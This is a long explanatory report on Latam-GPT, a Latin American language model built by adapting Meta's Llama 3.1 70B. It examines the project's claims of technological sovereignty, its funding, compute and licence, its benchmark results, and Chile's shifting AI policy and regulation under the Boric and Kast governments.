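# Latam-GPT as sovereign AI: its framing, Chilean AI policy and the regional governance debate

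## What Latam-GPT is and how its backers present it as sovereign

Latam-GPT is a large language model for Latin America and the Caribbean. A large language model is a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to write new text. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) coordinates the project, with help from universities, libraries, foundations and government bodies across the region. *What is Latam-GPT* (de Santos, 2026) describes CENIA as a private corporation with public funding.

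The engineers built Latam-GPT by taking Llama 3.1 70B, an existing model that the US company Meta lets others download, and training it further on regional text, mostly in Spanish and Portuguese. Latam-GPT is a base on which programmers can build applications for, say, schools, hospitals or customer service, rather than a chatbot. President Gabriel Boric presented it on 10 February 2026, and around 1 June CENIA released the weights, the numbers set during training that others need to run the model.

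Latam-GPT's backers call it a step towards technological sovereignty, meaning that the region would depend less on foreign states and firms for essential technology. But they use "sovereignty" to mean at least five different things, some much easier to deliver than others.

### History, money and partners

Work began in January 2023 according to the news agency AP, but the OECD's AI policy database entry, *Latam‑GPT* (2026), gives the start year as 2024. According to Context's *How Latam-GPT is building culturally relevant AI for the region*, Chile announced the project at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and Brazil joined that April under a memorandum with Chile. The launch took place in the studios of the television channel TVN, when Boric had about a month left in office. The Chilean outlet TVR reported that the ceremony opened with a poem by Gabriela Mistral and closed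 with the national folk ballet.

The first version cost about $550,000, very little for a model of this size. Sources differ on who paid. De Santos and *Latin America now has its first artificial intelligence model* (2026), from Chile's promotional site Marca Chile, name the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean (CAF) as the main source. But Rivero's *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities* (2026) attributes roughly $300,000 to CENIA and $250,000 to CAF. If so, CENIA paid more, and the first version may have been at least as much a Chilean expense as a regional one. Levy Daniel's *What Does AI Sovereignty Mean for Latin America?* (2026) also lists the Inter-American Development Bank and Chile's science ministry as funders, without giving amounts. The $550,000 presumably excludes unpaid work, since many of the more than 100 collaborators TVR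 mentions were volunteers. In October 2026 Microsoft promised a further $250,000 in credits for its cloud service, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026).

Other published figures disagree more sharply, and a few are wrong. The current figure for Latam-GPT's parameters, the adjustable values inside a model and the usual measure of its size, is 70 billion. The LatamGPT page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists 71 billion, a difference in rounding. CENIA's further training changed the values of the parameters but not their number, so the model is the same size as Llama 3.1 70B, the model CENIA started from. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025), a think-tank commentary published three months before the launch, gives 50 billion, which probably reflects an earlier plan.

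Some published parameter counts are errors. *Chile Launches Latam GPT in 2025, Matching ChatGPT 3.5 Power* (Valverde, 2025) lists 55 trillion parameters, which is not credible on this budget. *Launch of the First Open Large Language Model for Latin America* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Access Partnership, lists 70,000, most likely because "millones" was dropped from the Spanish "70.000 millones" (70 billion). Context, confusingly, used "70 billion" for the amount of training text, measured in tokens (words and fragments of words). That amount is now over 300 billion tokens, according to TeleSemana's report and *LatamGPT*, a set of slides by team member Florez (2026).

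The best current figure for Latam-GPT's partners is about 60 institutions in 15 countries, which TeleSemana gave in October 2026. The older figure of "more than 30 institutions" comes from the Chilean government's announcement in early 2025. The Mexican outlet Energy Magazine reported that figure along with a count of 60 specialists, and Marca Chile repeated both numbers on launch day. By then TVR was already reporting 65 formal alliances. Rivero's figure of 33 alliances, from a month later, may also come from the older material, though "institutions", "alliances" and "collaborators" do not always refer to the same thing.

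The count of eight contributing countries looks like an accident of reporting. *Latam-GPT* (2026), the launch report from the French news agency AFP, lists contributors from countries "including" Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay, so the full list is longer. AP's *Chile launches open-source AI model designed for Latin America* gives eight as the total.

### What "sovereign AI" means

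Brookings defines a country or region as having sovereign AI when it can control the systems it relies on well enough to keep them in line with its strategic interests, laws and ethics, culture and security. Under this definition, a model trained on a great deal of information about Peru would not give Peru sovereign AI if no one there could decide how the model changes or whether it keeps running. Levy Daniel warns that people share no single definition of sovereign AI and often use the term for incompatible ideas, so it helps to break the concept into parts.

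Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, do this with four pillars. Data means owning, governing and curating the material that goes into a model. Compute means chips, servers and cloud infrastructure. Models means control over the language models themselves, and norms means that local languages, values and cultural priorities shape them. Singh and Sengupta, who both work at the consultancy Accenture, score each pillar between 0 and 1 and combine the scores:

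S = aD + bC + cM + dN

The weights a, b, c and d add up to one, and each government sets them according to its priorities. Control over models has a formula of its own:

M = 1 − e^(−kx) + θDC, with a ceiling of 1

Here x is the money a country spends on models, k is how well its institutions turn money into ability, and θ is how strongly data and compute reinforce each other. The last term is a product, so if a country has no compute (C = 0), even excellent data adds nothing to its control over models.

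How much weight to give each element of sovereignty is a political choice, so someone who cares mostly about norms and someone who cares mostly about compute can agree on the facts about Latam-GPT and still reach opposite verdicts. Foreign components do not by themselves disqualify a project. Singh and Sengupta see both benefits and risks in openness to the outside world, and they expect a sensible government to accept some dependence. They ask whether the government chose that dependence deliberately.

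### Five claims under one word

The most common claim at the launch was about cultural representation. Aldo Valle, then science minister, said that Latin America "cannot simply be a passive user or recipient of artificial intelligence systems", because it could lose a significant part of its traditions that way. Boric said there is a lot of information about the siege of Calais but little about the siege of Chillán, a battle in Chile's war of independence. In The World's *An AI that speaks the languages of Latin America* (2025), Alexandra García, a project specialist at CENIA, recalls asking a chatbot how Chileans eat sopaipillas, discs of fried pumpkin dough that usually come with mustard, chili sauce or syrup. It gave her a recipe for fried bread with honey.

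This claim is about data and norms, and it is reasonable. The project's promoters say Spanish makes up about 4% of the text that goes into large models and Portuguese about 2%. But foreign companies can fix some of these failures themselves. When CENIA's engineers asked ChatGPT for recent Chilean books, it offered little beyond Pablo Neruda, and some of the titles did not exist. By the time Context reported this in 2025, the same question also brought up Gabriela Mistral and José Donoso. CENIA's own general manager told Brookings that meaningful representation of the region's diversity would probably take at least a decade.

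The claim about local capacity concerns people more than software. Marcelo Faccina, speaking for CAF at the launch, said that the aim was to "develop Latin America's own capabilities", and TVR paraphrased him as wanting to leave technological dependence behind. Álvaro Soto, CENIA's director, said the region was joining the AI revolution "as an active participant, developing its own technology". In Singh and Sengupta's terms, this is a bet on k: a region whose engineers have trained one large model will get more out of the money it spends on the next. That could be true even if the first model is mediocre. Levy Daniel objects that if people go on choosing the dominant models, Latin America remains a consumer of other people's AI. Rivero would rather compare the project with the alternative, in which the region only consumes AI. Both can be right, since Levy Daniel is talking about users and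 Rivero about engineers.

Soto also called Latam-GPT a "technological public good". According to Access Partnership's summary, the organisers described it as shared infrastructure for governments, universities, start-ups and companies. This has obvious appeal for a small ministry or university, which could never pay for such a model alone. Free access does not guarantee control, however. A hospital that downloads the model gains some independence because it can run it on its own machines, but a company in California can do the same.

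The claim of regional governance has the weakest support. Access Partnership described a model whose governance and priorities would be rooted in Latin American and Caribbean contexts, and attributed the idea to the initiative in general. None of the speakers in the launch coverage described a regional body that would decide on updates, data or permitted uses. Rodrigo Durán, CENIA's executive director, came closest when he told AP that a region cannot regulate a technology it does not understand. That is a good argument for training regulators, but it does not make the model accountable to 15 countries. For now, a Chilean corporation coordinates it.

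Finally, Boric wanted a say in global debates about AI. "We're at the table – we're not on the menu," he said, and he described the region as "an active and sovereign player in the economy of the future". The project's website, which Levy Daniel quotes, also promises to contribute to the global debate on AI. None of the four pillars measures influence in that debate. A government can gain a hearing by showing that it has built something, whatever chips it used. Boric's statement at the launch that Latin Americans were defending "our identity and our right to exist" was more about the region's standing than its control over the technology.

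### Independence from whom

Some press reports presented Latam-GPT, in the journalists' own words, as a way out of dependence on both the United States and China. IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* (2026) wrote of reducing reliance on "US and Chinese technology" and credited this to AFP. AFP's English launch report doesn't mention that aim. It describes a remedy for bias in a "US-centric industry" and mentions cheap Chinese models only as background to the global race. IntelliNews may have used another AFP dispatch. Latin America Reports' *Latam GPT* (2026) also set the project against competition from the United States and China, and Intelligent CIO LATAM's *LatamGPT* contrasted it with systems from "Silicon Valley or Beijing".

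The officials were vaguer, and in the launch coverage Boric, Valle, Soto and Faccina name neither China nor the United States as a power to be independent of. Soto spoke of models from "other parts of the world". Marca Chile mentions China once, alongside France, as a country with its own local initiative. The closest an official came to naming a power was a year earlier, when Valle's predecessor, Aisén Etcheverry, said that the capacity to build AI "cannot be concentrated in a few companies or nations". The plural "nations" could include China. The website is more direct about companies, offering "an open alternative to the dominance of big tech companies", which in practice mostly means American ones. Amazon's cloud division was among the presenters at the launch, which may be one reason nobody on stage was more specific.

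### From a match for ChatGPT 3.5 to a base for developers

The project's promises became more modest between 2025 and 2026. In February 2025, Valverde reported that the official launch was planned for June of that year, with capabilities comparable to ChatGPT 3.5, the version of OpenAI's chatbot that made the technology famous in late 2022. According to Energy Magazine, the government planned three versions of the model, infrastructure in Chile, and data hosting at the University of Tarapacá in the country's north.

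By the middle of 2025 the launch date had moved to September, and Context described the model's architecture as closer to ChatGPT-2 than to GPT-4. Carlos Aspillaga, a CENIA engineer, now spoke of "a niche where we can actually outperform them" rather than of matching other models in general. In August The World reported another delay, to late 2025, and said developers and institutions would get access first, with the general public following in a second phase. At the launch in February 2026 Soto stressed that the project did not aim to compete with the large global models. Alejandro Barros of the University of Chile told AFP that it had "no chance" of competing with them on such a budget.

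This was only a partial reversal. The plan of early 2025 already included a trained base on which each country could build its own applications, and Durán at the time described the main objective as an open model that would encourage research. But the comparison with a famous product disappeared, and it had been the only public standard by which outsiders could judge whether the project had succeeded. The plan for infrastructure in Chile also slipped, and the team trained the first version on a US company's cloud.

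Latam-GPT's weights were released almost a year after the first planned date. The language-model researcher vgaraujov noted in *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)* that they came without benchmark scores, then ran some independent tests. One of the first companies to adopt the model is Digevo, a Chilean firm that plans to use it in customer-service bots for airlines and shops. Its director, Roberto Musso, says his clients want people to be able to write and get answers in the local language.

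## Which parts of the model the region controls, and what it gained

A bot that Digevo builds on Latam-GPT will depend on a model that Meta trained, text that Latin American institutions supplied, and computers that someone has to own or rent. Different organisations control these parts, some of which would be much easier to replace than others.

| Layer | Who controls it | What the region can do on its own |
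|---|---|---|
| Base model | Meta | Keep and change the copy it has, but not obtain a successor unless Meta offers one |
| Regional text | CENIA and its partners | Use it to train any other model |
| Computers for training | Amazon, for the first version | Rent elsewhere, or train in Chile once a large enough machine exists |
| Computers for running the model | Microsoft, for CENIA's own operation | Move to any machine with enough memory |
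| Finished weights | CENIA, within the limits of Meta's licence | Run and modify them indefinitely while obeying the licence |

### How CENIA turned Llama into Latam-GPT

During training, a model predicts the next token in a passage, and software then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more likely. Meta trained the Llama 3.1 family on about 15 trillion tokens of public text from no later than December 2023, according to its model card, *Llama 3.1 8B*. Meta classed only 8% of those tokens as multilingual, according to a passage of its technical paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. That is still about 1.2 trillion tokens, four times CENIA's entire corpus, although many languages shared them.

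CENIA added two stages of training. In the first, continued pretraining, the engineers again trained the model to predict text, using new material and starting from Meta's parameters instead of random ones. Florez, who led this work, split the training into 240 billion tokens of general material and 60 billion of higher-quality text and questions with answers. In the second, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from example requests and answers. Without this stage, a model given a question may continue the text with more questions instead of answering.

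The region controls the corpus more fully than any other layer of the model. Latam-GPT's model card, in a copy that the Hugging Face user StudioRose95 posted as *aaaaaaaaaaaaa*, describes about 297 billion tokens covering 20 countries, which CENIA gathered through an alliance of more than 75 institutions. The sources include universities, national libraries and congresses, and Florez notes that web crawlers had never collected many of them. Regional names and dialect words are rare in ordinary web text, which gives a model few examples to learn from, so the engineers have to deliberately increase their share of the training data.

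Not all of the 297 billion tokens come from the region. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (Karmim, Pino and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture of Spanish, Portuguese and English, "a significant portion" of which came directly from the region. IntelliNews reported that CENIA also generated synthetic text to fill gaps. The project has so far done less for Indigenous languages than its publicity suggested. Marca Chile (June 2025) wrote about pilots with Rapa Nui and Mapudungun, but the released version supports only Spanish, Portuguese and English.

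Outsiders cannot yet check most of this. The model card listed the corpus, a data catalogue and a technical report as coming "soon", but none of them seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In July the LatamGPT page on Hugging Face had only two models, the fine-tuned one and a small one that estimates how predictable a text is. CENIA had not released the model as it stood after the first of its two training stages. A Peruvian university that wants to do its own fine-tuning therefore has to start from the finished model, which already reflects CENIA's choices about how it should answer.

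### Two percent of the computing

Engineers estimate the computing that goes into training with a simple rule:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. With 70 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, CENIA's continued pretraining comes to about 1.3 × 10^23 operations (6 × 70 billion × 300 billion). Meta's original training used 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, so CENIA's share of the combined total is about 2%.

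The regional text came last and was far more concentrated, so it can affect the model's answers about the region more than its volume suggests. The 2% figure is therefore not a useful measure of how Latin American the model is. It is a better guide to how much work the region would have to replace if it wanted its own base model.

It also casts doubt on one of the project's estimates. Florez estimated that continued pretraining would take six days on 128 of Nvidia's H200 chips and cost $360,000. Meta's 70B model took 7 million GPU hours, and 2% of that is 140,000 hours, or about a month and a half on 128 chips. (Meta used H100s, which calculate at about the same speed.) Six days would be enough only if every chip ran near its theoretical peak the whole time. The cost also fits the longer run better, since it comes to roughly $2.60 per GPU hour instead of nearly $20. If $360,000 is close to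 the actual cost, about two thirds of the first version's $550,000 budget went on computing.

### Amazon's computers, then Microsoft's

CENIA developed the first version of Latam-GPT on Amazon Web Services, according to Euronews (2026) and IntelliNews, although Marca Chile had written in 2025 that the model was trained at centres such as the University of Tarapacá. Once a training run ends, however, the cloud provider has no further control over the weights. CENIA will depend on Amazon or another provider again only when it wants to train a new version.

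CENIA relies on Microsoft to meet the daily cost of running Latam-GPT. The model was already running on Microsoft's Azure cloud when the two organisations announced a two-year memorandum in October 2026. Microsoft's $250,000 in credits lasts only until February 2027, according to TeleSemana, and it is unclear who will pay after that. Microsoft's AI for Good Lab will also help draw up CENIA's technical plan. This may matter more than the credits because it gives an American company influence over what the project does next.

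CENIA could leave Azure without permission. The weights take up about 140 gigabytes of graphics memory at standard precision, so several expensive GPUs could run the model, and the outside hosting company Featherless AI already lists it as *Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0* (2026). In TEKIOS's *LatamGPT suma el respaldo de Microsoft* (2026), Soto calls the model regional infrastructure "and not a product" because institutions can build on it. But to run it themselves, they must be able to afford the GPUs. Most schools and small municipalities can't, so they will depend on whoever hosts it.

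A Chilean supercomputer was supposed to reduce this dependence. When Latam-GPT launched in February 2026, IntelliNews reported that later versions would run on a $4.5 million machine at the University of Tarapacá, which the university would have working in the first half of the year. On 6 December 2026, Cooperativa's radio programme *Congreso Futuro* interviewed David Laroze, a researcher at the university, about what it still called a "project to install" a high-performance computing centre in Arica, so the machine is at least five months late.

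If it does arrive, it should be big enough to be useful. At about $43,000 per installed H100, the price used in a feasibility study for Brazil and Mexico (see below), $4.5 million would buy around 100 chips, not far short of the 128 in Florez's estimate. Chile could then host a training run like the first one, though CENIA would still be using American chips and, unless it changes course, a foreign base model. Manuel Reyes, an engineering academic at Andrés Bello University, told La Tercera that Latam-GPT was a valuable step but "still depends on external infrastructure", which remains true ten months after the launch.

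### What Meta can and cannot take back

Latam-GPT's weights are open, but Meta's Llama 3.1 Community License applies to every copy. The licence is free of charge and allows commercial use. Anyone who distributes the model, or a product containing it, must pass on the licence and display the words "Built with Llama". Any distributed model built from Llama must also have a name beginning with "Llama", so the official file is called Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0, although ministers call the model Latam-GPT.

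Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 need separate permission, which Meta can refuse. That threshold is larger than the population of Latin America and the Caribbean, so the rule hardly affects the region's own firms. A company that grows past the threshold after the release date doesn't need the permission.

The rules on use matter more for a claim of sovereignty. Meta prohibits military uses, espionage and the operation of critical infrastructure, among other things. A defence ministry or power grid operator therefore could not use Latam-GPT for these purposes without breaching the licence, and they are among the purposes for which a state would most want its own model. CENIA cannot waive the ban. The licence also requires users to obey applicable trade laws, which could cause difficulties in Cuba, whose text is in the corpus.

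But the licence has no clause that lets Meta cancel at will or start charging. Meta can end the licence of a user who breaches the terms, and that user must then delete the model. A hospital in Bogotá that follows the terms can keep running its copy even if Meta stops distributing Llama. As between Meta and CENIA, CENIA owns the changes it made. Meta could still withhold its next model, since nothing obliges it to publish a successor on similar terms.

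Meta keeps the "most recent copy" of its use policy on its website, so it could perhaps argue that later restrictions bind existing users. Anyone who sues claiming that Llama infringes their intellectual property automatically loses the licence. A Latin American publisher that sued Meta for training on its books would therefore lose the right to use Latam-GPT, even if it had given CENIA the same books. California's courts have exclusive jurisdiction over any dispute about the licence, which would not normally be true of a system that a region can govern by its own laws.

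### What the regional training changed

The most detailed public evidence on the model's quality comes from Vladimir Araujo, the researcher behind the site vgaraujov. He is a friendly critic who published a paper with Soto in 2021. After the weights came out in June 2026, he tested Latam-GPT using only questions in Spanish. He compared it with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which Meta fine-tuned from the same base, and with two newer, smaller models, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B.

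| Test (number of questions) | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO, regional culture (104,847) | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque, regional culture (500) | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX, academic subjects (11,759) | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM, school mathematics (250) | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| EQ-Bench, emotional reasoning (168) | 69.0 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
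| HeadQA, medical exams (2,742) | 51.2 | 50.4 | not valid | 52.0 |

The team behind Latam-GPT made both cultural tests. It generated CHOCLO's questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and drew Trueque's from six months of chats with Latin American users. Araujo used another language model, gpt-5.4-mini, to decide whether each answer on these tests meant the same as the reference answer.

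Latam-GPT scored highest on CHOCLO, 1.9 points above Llama 3.1 Instruct, which beat Gemma by 6.3 points. Araujo takes Latam-GPT's result as a sign that the regional corpus supplied facts missing from the newer models' training data. This explains only part of the result, because Llama beat Gemma without being trained on CENIA's corpus. Most of the lead over the newer models probably existed before CENIA started, perhaps because a model with 70 billion parameters can store more obscure facts than one with 31 billion.

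A gain of 1.9 points on more than 100,000 questions is too large to be luck in the choice of questions, though a consistent bias in the judge could still produce it. Trueque is far smaller, so Latam-GPT's 2.6-point lead over Llama there could easily be chance, but Gemma's lead of almost 13 points is too large for that. Because Trueque's questions come from real people, it may better reflect what users in the region will ask.

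Latam-GPT scored almost 16 points lower than Llama on academic subjects. Araujo suspects the main cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new text overwrites the parameters that a model's old abilities relied on. He presents this as a hypothesis, and he would need the version from before fine-tuning to test it, which CENIA has not released. In his other post on the same results, *Local Knowledge at a Price* (vgaraujov), he is less careful and treats the scores as a comparison with the base model, when the comparison is with Meta's instruction-tuned version.

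The difference matters because Meta's fine-tuning used over 25 million synthetic examples as well as human feedback, so some of the gap may come from CENIA's weaker fine-tuning. Araujo replies that instruction tuning usually raises such scores a little, but this holds only when the tuning goes well. MMLU-ProX counts only exact matches, so a model loses marks for correct answers in the wrong format. A user of the LatamGPT page had reported that the model sometimes got stuck repeating a single token.

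Still, forgetting is more likely to be the main cause, because CENIA's engineers had seen it themselves. Florez showed a fall from 73% to 63% on MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, as an example of what can go wrong in continued pretraining. The team then tried smaller adjustments to the parameters and mixed science and mathematics text back in, so that the model kept training on subjects it had already learned. It isn't clear how well this worked in the released model.

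Araujo ran each test once, except that he discarded Gemma's HeadQA result as a technical fault. He tested nothing in Portuguese, the language of the region's largest country. He also switched off the step-by-step reasoning of the two newer models, which probably makes Latam-GPT look better by comparison. CENIA does not appear to have published official scores to check his against.

Another test may eventually help, though the row for Latam-GPT in its results is still blank. Karmim and colleagues, some of whom work at CENIA, wrote more than 23,000 multiple-choice questions about the cultures of 20 Latin American countries. Every general model they tested did better on similar questions about Spain, which supports the complaint that Latin America is under-represented. But the gap was small for the best of them, the French model Mistral-large, which got 85.4% right on Spanish-speaking Latin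 America and 87.6% on Spain. PatagonIA, a Chilean rival to Latam-GPT, scored 82.0% on the Latin American questions, below two of Mistral's general models.

### Build, adapt or curate

The most independent alternative to continued pretraining is to train a model from scratch, as Switzerland has done. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) estimates what this would cost in Brazil and Mexico. It assumes 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for V3, and training periods of 90 or 150 days. Training would cost $8–14 million with Nvidia's H100 chips and $19–32 million with the older A100, which is cheaper per chip but much slower. Electricity accounts for very little of either figure.

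These estimates are low because they cover hardware and power but leave out salaries, data collection and failed runs. The totals for the two countries are also almost identical, even though Brazil charges a 16% import duty that should add about $2 million to the most expensive H100 option. Scaling up Florez's figures for shorter runs gives a similar range of $9 million to $18 million for training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens.

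A group of Latin American governments could afford to train a model from scratch, but CENIA, with $550,000, could not. Florez described the team's approach as "Reuse, do not re-train". For $360,000, CENIA adapted a model that Meta had already trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even a modest run from scratch, on 2 trillion tokens, would have cost $1.2 million and produced a much weaker model. Brookings describes CENIA's approach as a middle path because it changes the model more than the cheapest adaptation methods, which leave the original parameters almost untouched. However, a region that adapts a model also inherits its limits. Gemma and Qwen are about two years newer than Latam-GPT's base model, and they are far ahead of Latam-GPT on academic subjects despite being less than half its size.

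Araujo therefore asks whether Latin America should train models at all. Newer models surpass any given model within months, but a good corpus stays useful because engineers can use it with whichever model is best at the time. They can fine-tune a newer model on it or use retrieval, in which the model looks up relevant passages before it answers. The argument is strong when the goal is cultural representation. A Chilean student would probably be better off with a leading model that can answer questions about Chillán than with a weaker one trained in the region.

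Building only a corpus is a much less convincing route to independence. If CENIA shares its corpus with everyone, foreign companies can use it to improve their products, giving people in the region even less reason to use alternatives. Florez asks who will decide what gets censored, priced out or discontinued, and a corpus gives the region no say in that. A team that only curates data also learns less about training large models, which was one of the project's main aims.

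The same corpus can support both CENIA's own model and models built by others. Giving Gemma 4 access to it through retrieval would test whether Gemma then beats Latam-GPT on CHOCLO as well as on Trueque. Outsiders cannot run this experiment until CENIA publishes the corpus.

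## Latam-GPT in Chilean AI policy, from Boric to Kast

Microsoft's credits for operating Latam-GPT run out in February 2027, and training a second version would require new funding. The Chilean state is the obvious source, but Gabriel Boric's government left office a month after launching the model. President José Antonio Kast's government, in power since 11 March 2026, has its own idea of how Chile should benefit from AI.

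### The National AI Policy

Chile has had a National AI Policy since 2021. The government of Sebastián Piñera, Boric's predecessor, had planned to launch it in April 2020, but social unrest and then the pandemic delayed it, according to the OECD's *AI National Policy* (2025). One of the policy's three parts covers "enabling factors", which the science ministry's *Plan de Acción* divides into talent, technological infrastructure and data. Another covers the development and adoption of AI, and the third covers its ethics, regulation, and social and economic effects.

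Boric's government updated the policy in 2024. The official text, the Diario Oficial's *Aprueba actualización de la “Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial”* (2025), came out the following January and applies until 2031, beyond the end of Kast's term. The policy has already continued through one change of government, from right to left, so the return to the right will not necessarily end it.

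Its stated aim is to promote the ethical and responsible development and use of AI, so that the technology contributes to a new model of growth. It sets out three principles: AI should serve people, it should support sustainable development, and Chile should pursue it together with other countries, companies, universities and civil society. Under the second, the ministry promises to keep developing AI in a way that takes account of conditions in Chile and Latin America.

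That promise would fit Latam-GPT, but the policy's introduction, aim and principles don't mention the model. The decree dates from April 2024, ten months before Chile announced the project in Paris. According to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con más de 100 acciones comprometidas para 2026* (2024), the update came with an action plan containing more than 100 commitments for 2026. It is unclear whether any of the commitments mention Latam-GPT.

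The outgoing ministry later linked Latam-GPT to the AI policy in its handover report, *Traspaso de Gobierno 2022-2026*. The report lists the Latin American language model among "strategic projects aligned with the policy" and gives it an eight-page chapter, twice as many pages as supercomputing gets. This suggests that Kast's government could stop supporting Latam-GPT and still keep to the policy's general aims, since a project aligned with a policy is easier to drop than one the policy requires.

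The ministry also came to use the word "sovereignty" more often. The policy's opening chapters use it only once, as an adjective, in the statement that Chile has the fastest internet in Latin America but lacks "sovereign" high-performance computing for AI. The 2024 update concentrated on ethics and governance because the ministry had concluded that the state's ability to regulate and supervise AI was one of the main gaps.

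By the time of the handover report, technological sovereignty had become the first of three reasons why the policy matters. The ministry notes that the United States, China and Europe develop more than 90% of advanced models. It wants Chile to depend less on other countries and to be able to adapt models and tools to local data, language and conditions. CENIA adapted Llama in this way, so Latam-GPT meets the ministry's later, looser standard, but it does nothing about the shortage of computing that the policy identified.

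### CENIA and the ministry

CENIA is a private corporation, but it is very close to the science ministry. Its director, Álvaro Soto, sat on the expert committee listed in the ministry's edition of the *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), as did the head of ANID, the state research agency. CENIA also helped the ministry carry out a UNESCO assessment of Chile's readiness for AI, which involved more than 300 people and shaped the policy update. The handover report calls the relationship a "strategic alliance".

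CENIA also produces the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA), on which the ministry based its diagnosis, including the remark about sovereign computing. So an organisation that would benefit from a national supercomputer supplied the evidence that Chile needed one. The evidence may well be right, since CENIA had to train Latam-GPT on Amazon's machines. But the ministry's case for public spending would be stronger if an organisation with less to gain had made the same assessment.

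It is unclear how much public money CENIA receives each year, or what the 2027 budget gives it. The $300,000 that Rivero says CENIA put into the first version may have come partly from the state, but no breakdown seems to exist. The 2026 edition of ILIA, which again ranked Chile first, found that AI strategies in the region were advancing faster than their funding, as Corvalán reported in *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA* (2026).

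### A bill modelled on Europe's

A government can also gain control over AI by regulating it, and Boric's government pursued both a law and a model. A law can cover foreign systems that Chile could never afford to build. If sovereign AI means AI that a country can govern by its own laws, a good law might do more for Chile's sovereignty than a Chilean model would.

Congress merged the government's bill with an older one from 2023. By late 2026 the combined bill had reached its second constitutional stage, which means that the Chamber of Deputies had passed it and the Senate was considering it. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026) describes a text inspired by the European Union's AI Act, in which the more harm a system can do, the more obligations fall on whoever develops or uses it. The bill has four levels of risk:

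- **Unacceptable:** the bill bans these systems. Examples are social scoring, manipulation that causes harm, and real-time facial or other biometric recognition in public spaces, with narrow exceptions.
- **High:** strict limits and extra duties apply, and the state can audit the system. The bill is especially strict about education, employment, health and public order.
- **Limited:** lighter duties apply.
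- **No evident risk:** the bill asks for little or nothing.

Under this scheme, a system's risk level depends mostly on how people use the model. Digevo's customer-service bots would probably count as limited risk. If another company used Latam-GPT to sort job applications, that system would probably be high risk, even though both use the same model.

A new public body would supervise all this and could impose fines of up to 20,000 UTM, a Chilean accounting unit that rises with inflation. In December 2026 the maximum fine was worth about $1.4 million, more than twice the cost of Latam-GPT's first version. A fine that a large foreign company could easily pay might put a Chilean start-up out of business, which lends some support to the complaint that strict rules favour the companies Chile already depends on.

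### Lincolao's alternative

Ximena Lincolao, Kast's science minister, called the bill "incongruous" and objected that it followed European legislation focused on preventing risks and banning things. She preferred the approach of the United States and Singapore, which she saw as encouraging investment and innovation, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). In September she took a delegation to Washington, where they visited NASA and the White House, and gathered ideas about standards and governance, according to Corvalán's *Con visitas a la NASA y a la Casa Blanca* (2026).

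By October Lincolao was planning a text with no risk categories. Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026) quotes her as wanting to enable "development, creation, testing and experimentation" at every level. She argued that a country that only observes is a passenger, and called the choice between innovation and safety a false one. That is partly true, since people are more willing to use technology they trust. But legislators still have to choose when the two conflict, as when a ban on facial recognition in the street stops someone from selling it.

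The new bill was part of a larger programme. In August the ministry set six priorities for 2026–2030. In explaining the aim, Lincolao said Chile "cannot limit itself to consuming artificial intelligence" but must also "create with it". *Ministerio de Ciencia fija seis ejes para 2026-2030* (Arriaza, 2026) covers both the priorities and the plan for the bill.

Her draft offered technology firms 100% accelerated depreciation. A firm that spent $10 million on servers could deduct all of it from its taxable profits at once, instead of over several years as is normal. The total deduction would be the same, but the treasury would wait longer for its money. The finance ministry, Segpres (the ministry that manages the government's business in Congress) and Kast's own advisers then objected to the draft, according to Cooperativa's *“Pasada de máquina” de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026).

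The tax break could have brought more computers to Chile, where Chilean law would apply to them. Foreign companies would probably have owned most of them, though, so CENIA would still have been a customer.

The ministry had promised its text for the end of September but missed the date. On 26 October the Senate's committee on future challenges and science approved the existing bill "in general" without the ministry's text, according to Gandolfi (2026), in *Ley de IA en Chile*. The unanimous vote committed the senators only to the idea of having a law and left every article open to change. The committee proposed 4 December as the deadline for amendments.

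Lincolao met that deadline on Friday 4 December, when the government sent the Senate a substitute amendment that would replace the whole bill. *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (Olmos and Rivera, 2026) describes the amendment as an "enabling" framework law with a strong focus on the state. Lincolao said it enshrined "the freedom to innovate".

| | Boric government's bill | Kast government's substitute |
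|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Four | None, according to Lincolao's plan in October |
| Prior authorisation | Bans on some uses and strict duties for high-risk ones | Not required to develop, use or adopt AI |
| Sanctions | Fines of up to 20,000 UTM under the AI law itself | Left to general laws and the laws of each sector |
| Foreign example | European Union | United States and Singapore |

The substitute's lack of prior authorisation may change less than it seems to, since CNN Chile describes the Boric bill as working through bans, duties and audits, and does not list a general permit for AI systems among its main features. The change in sanctions is probably bigger. If a bank's AI system unfairly refused someone a loan, the Boric bill would let an AI regulator audit the system and fine the bank, while under the substitute the customer would have to rely on banking, consumer or data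 law.

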